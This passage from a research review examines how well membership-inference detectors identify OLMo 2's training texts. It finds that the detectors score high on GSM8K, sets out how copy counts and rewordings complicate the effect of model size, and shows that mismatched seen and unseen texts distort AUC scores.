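|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (DCLM-Baseline) | pretraining | 0.62 | 0.64 | 9.00 |
| Academic papers (peS2o) | pretraining | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
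| Maths web pages (OpenWebMath) | pretraining | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Python code | pretraining | 0.59 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Java code | pretraining | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | mid-training | 0.88 | 0.91 | 6.00 |
| Maths forum posts | mid-training | 0.61 | 0.65 | 6.00 |
| Programming forum posts | mid-training | 0.61 | 0.65 | 6.00 |
| Multilingual instructions (Aya) | post-training | 0.59 | 0.61 | 2.09 |
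| Chatbot logs (WildChat) | post-training | 0.62 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Preference data from WildChat | post-training | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| GSM8K with worked examples | post-training | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| MATH with worked examples | post-training | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

The three sets of curated maths problems score far higher than the rest. Mathematical content alone can't explain this, since maths web pages and forum posts score about the same as other text.

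The curated maths sets also explain most of the apparent difference between training stages. Excluding them lowers the AUC for the eight best detectors from 0.58 to 0.57 on pretraining data, from 0.75 to 0.61 on mid-training data and from 0.65 to 0.55 on post-training data. It would also lower the zlib ratio's overall average from 0.68 to about 0.60.

On GSM8K, passage-level detection works very well for the larger models. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the zlib ratio identified 97% of the training questions at a 5% false-positive rate. In Zarzecki and colleagues' tests, CoDeC gave the GSM8K training set a score of 17% on a model of the same family and size. OLMo 2's token probabilities clearly contain evidence of training on these questions, but CoDeC did not detect it.

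ReCaLL's result may help explain that failure. Its AUC on GSM8K was 0.10, and 0.01 on the 13-billion-parameter model, so it separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Shi and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's rigid format turns the prefix into a worked demonstration, which improves predictions on the seen questions instead of disrupting them.

ReCaLL's use of a ratio may also contribute to the reversal. Suppose a memorized question has an average log-probability of −0.5, an unseen one has −2.0, and the prefix raises both by 0.2. The ReCaLL ratios are then 0.6 and 0.9, and the lower ratio wrongly marks the memorized question as unseen. CoDeC uses only the sign of the change, so this can't explain its reversed scores on the larger OLMo 2 models. Its scores would be reversed if the prefix helped more often on memorized questions than on unseen ones.

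### Copies, rewordings and model size

Shi and colleagues argue against repetition as the explanation for the GSM8K result. The web pages have nine copies on average and an AUC of 0.62, while the MATH problems have 1.5 copies and an AUC of 0.74. The forum posts are an even better comparison because OLMo 2's developers used them in the same mid-training runs as GSM8K and repeated them equally often. Their AUC is only 0.61.

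But the copy counts are incomplete. The count of 1.25 for GSM8K with worked examples covers only the reinforcement learning stage, although the developers had already used the same questions in mid-training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and normally doesn't train it to predict the wording of the question. The low loss on these questions therefore probably comes from earlier stages.

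The counts also exclude the rewritten and altered GSM8K questions in the mid-training data. That data includes part of MetaMath, a dataset of problems derived from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The forum posts had no comparable set of imitations. These imitations seem a likelier reason for the high scores than anything special about curated maths, though nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could test it by adding two random halves of a new problem set to the training data, one with rewordings and one without.

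The number of copies also complicates the effect of model size. For the three larger models, which are averages of several mid-training runs, the counts below cover all the runs:

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GSM8K in mid-training | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| zlib AUC, GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| zlib AUC, pretraining domains | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that detection improves up to 13 billion parameters and then levels off. On GSM8K, the AUC follows the number of copies as closely as it follows model size, and it had little room to rise above 0.99. In the pretraining domains, where repetition varies much less, the AUC hardly changes with model size.

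### What happens when the texts don't match

To measure the effect of distribution shift, the team built a second version of the benchmark for seven domains. They kept the unseen texts but drew the seen ones at random from the training data, matching only the number of texts and tokens. The models are the same, so any change in AUC comes from the choice of seen text. These are approximate AUCs for the maths web pages, averaged over the four models:

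| Detector | Matched text | Mismatched text |
|---|---|---|
| EM-MIA | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Min-K% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| CAMIA | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| PAC (compares the text with word-swapped copies) | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Lowercase (compares the text with a lower-case copy) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| zlib ratio | 0.59 | 0.28 |

A researcher with only the mismatched set would conclude that EM-MIA is nearly perfect and that the zlib ratio is worse than random guessing. Across the seven domains, switching from matched to mismatched text raised scores by as much as 0.42 and lowered them by as much as 0.31. The scores of all 14 detectors tested changed significantly on at least three domains, and most rose on some and fell on others. Mismatched text can therefore inflate a detector's score or hide a signal, so a low score on a poorly matched benchmark is weak evidence that the detector fails.

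A recent test on OLMo 3 produced a similar spread of scores. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) give a model the beginning of a text and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the real ending or one of several decoys. They expect text from the training data to become easier to reconstruct. With ArXiv papers from OLMo 3's corpus as seen text and later papers as unseen text, the best version of their method reached an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.711 for loss, 0.423 for the zlib ratio and 0.374 for Min-K%++.

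Scores that far below 0.5 suggest that the papers differ in more than whether OLMo 3 trained on them. The best version also scored 0.903 on paraphrased papers, but it may be detecting either memory that survives rewording or newer topics. On a set of Wikipedia articles designed to reduce the difference in date, it scored 0.606 with another model, Qwen2 7B, which is better than Min-K%++ at 0.506 but well below 0.924.

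### Other models

The findings carry over to the few other models that Shi and colleagues could test. They ran the five best detectors and compared the average AUCs with those for OLMo 2 models of similar size:

| Text | Model | AUC | AUC for similar OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OLMo 3 7B | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | OLMo 3 32B | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Web pages | DCLM-Baseline 1B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Web pages | SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
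| Maths web pages | DCLM-Baseline 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Maths web pages | DCLM-Baseline 7B | 0.56 | 0.55 |

SmolLM2 had also trained on FineWeb-Edu, another collection of web pages, so the team searched its 1.5 billion documents for the 134 test pages that were meant to be unseen. Eight of the pages shared at least 61% of their 13-grams with FineWeb-Edu, and none of the others shared more than 13%. Without this search, about 6% of the test pages would have been wrongly labelled as unseen.

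All these models trained on the seen texts, so similar scores could reflect training or a leftover difference between the seen and unseen texts. Testing the detectors on a model that trained on neither group would separate the two explanations. Pythia could be that model for GSM8K, because its corpus is older than the benchmark. If the detectors scored 0.5 on Pythia, the high scores on OLMo would have to come from training.

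### Small samples and finished models

The team limited each domain to about 217,000 tokens, the amount in the unseen GSM8K questions. GSM8K questions are short, so the limit allowed 1,040 per group, but only 150 web pages and 56 Java files. After they set aside a tenth for tuning, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.035 for web pages and 0.06 for Java. The gap between GSM8K and everything else is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the other subsets is uncertain.

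The results on the preference data are harder to interpret. Loss had an AUC below 0.5 on all four models, averaging 0.42. The training method could cause this, because it lowers the probability of answers that a judge rejected. But the team had to generate the unseen answers by rerunning the developers' procedure, and those answers may be easier to predict.

Besides ArXiv and AlgebraicStack, OLMo-Detect leaves out Wikipedia, because the team found no unused text from the same source, and FLAN, because they could not match the lengths. It also leaves out instructions with formatting rules, because the team could not match their vocabulary.

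All four OLMo 2 models had also finished post-training. This makes the test realistic, since most people use post-trained models, but the later training may have weakened the traces of pretraining data. The scores for web pages and papers could therefore be low partly because the models saw those texts earlier in training. Researchers could test this by running the same texts through the base models and earlier checkpoints, which are public.

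The experiment by Banaei and colleagues is better suited to that question. It assigned the two groups by coin toss, so they differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The team saved 24 checkpoints from each run and then put both models through OLMo 2's official post-training, so researchers can score the same documents at every stage and see how much of the trace remains. The drawback is that this method requires repeating part of the model's training, while matching texts afterwards requires only the released data.
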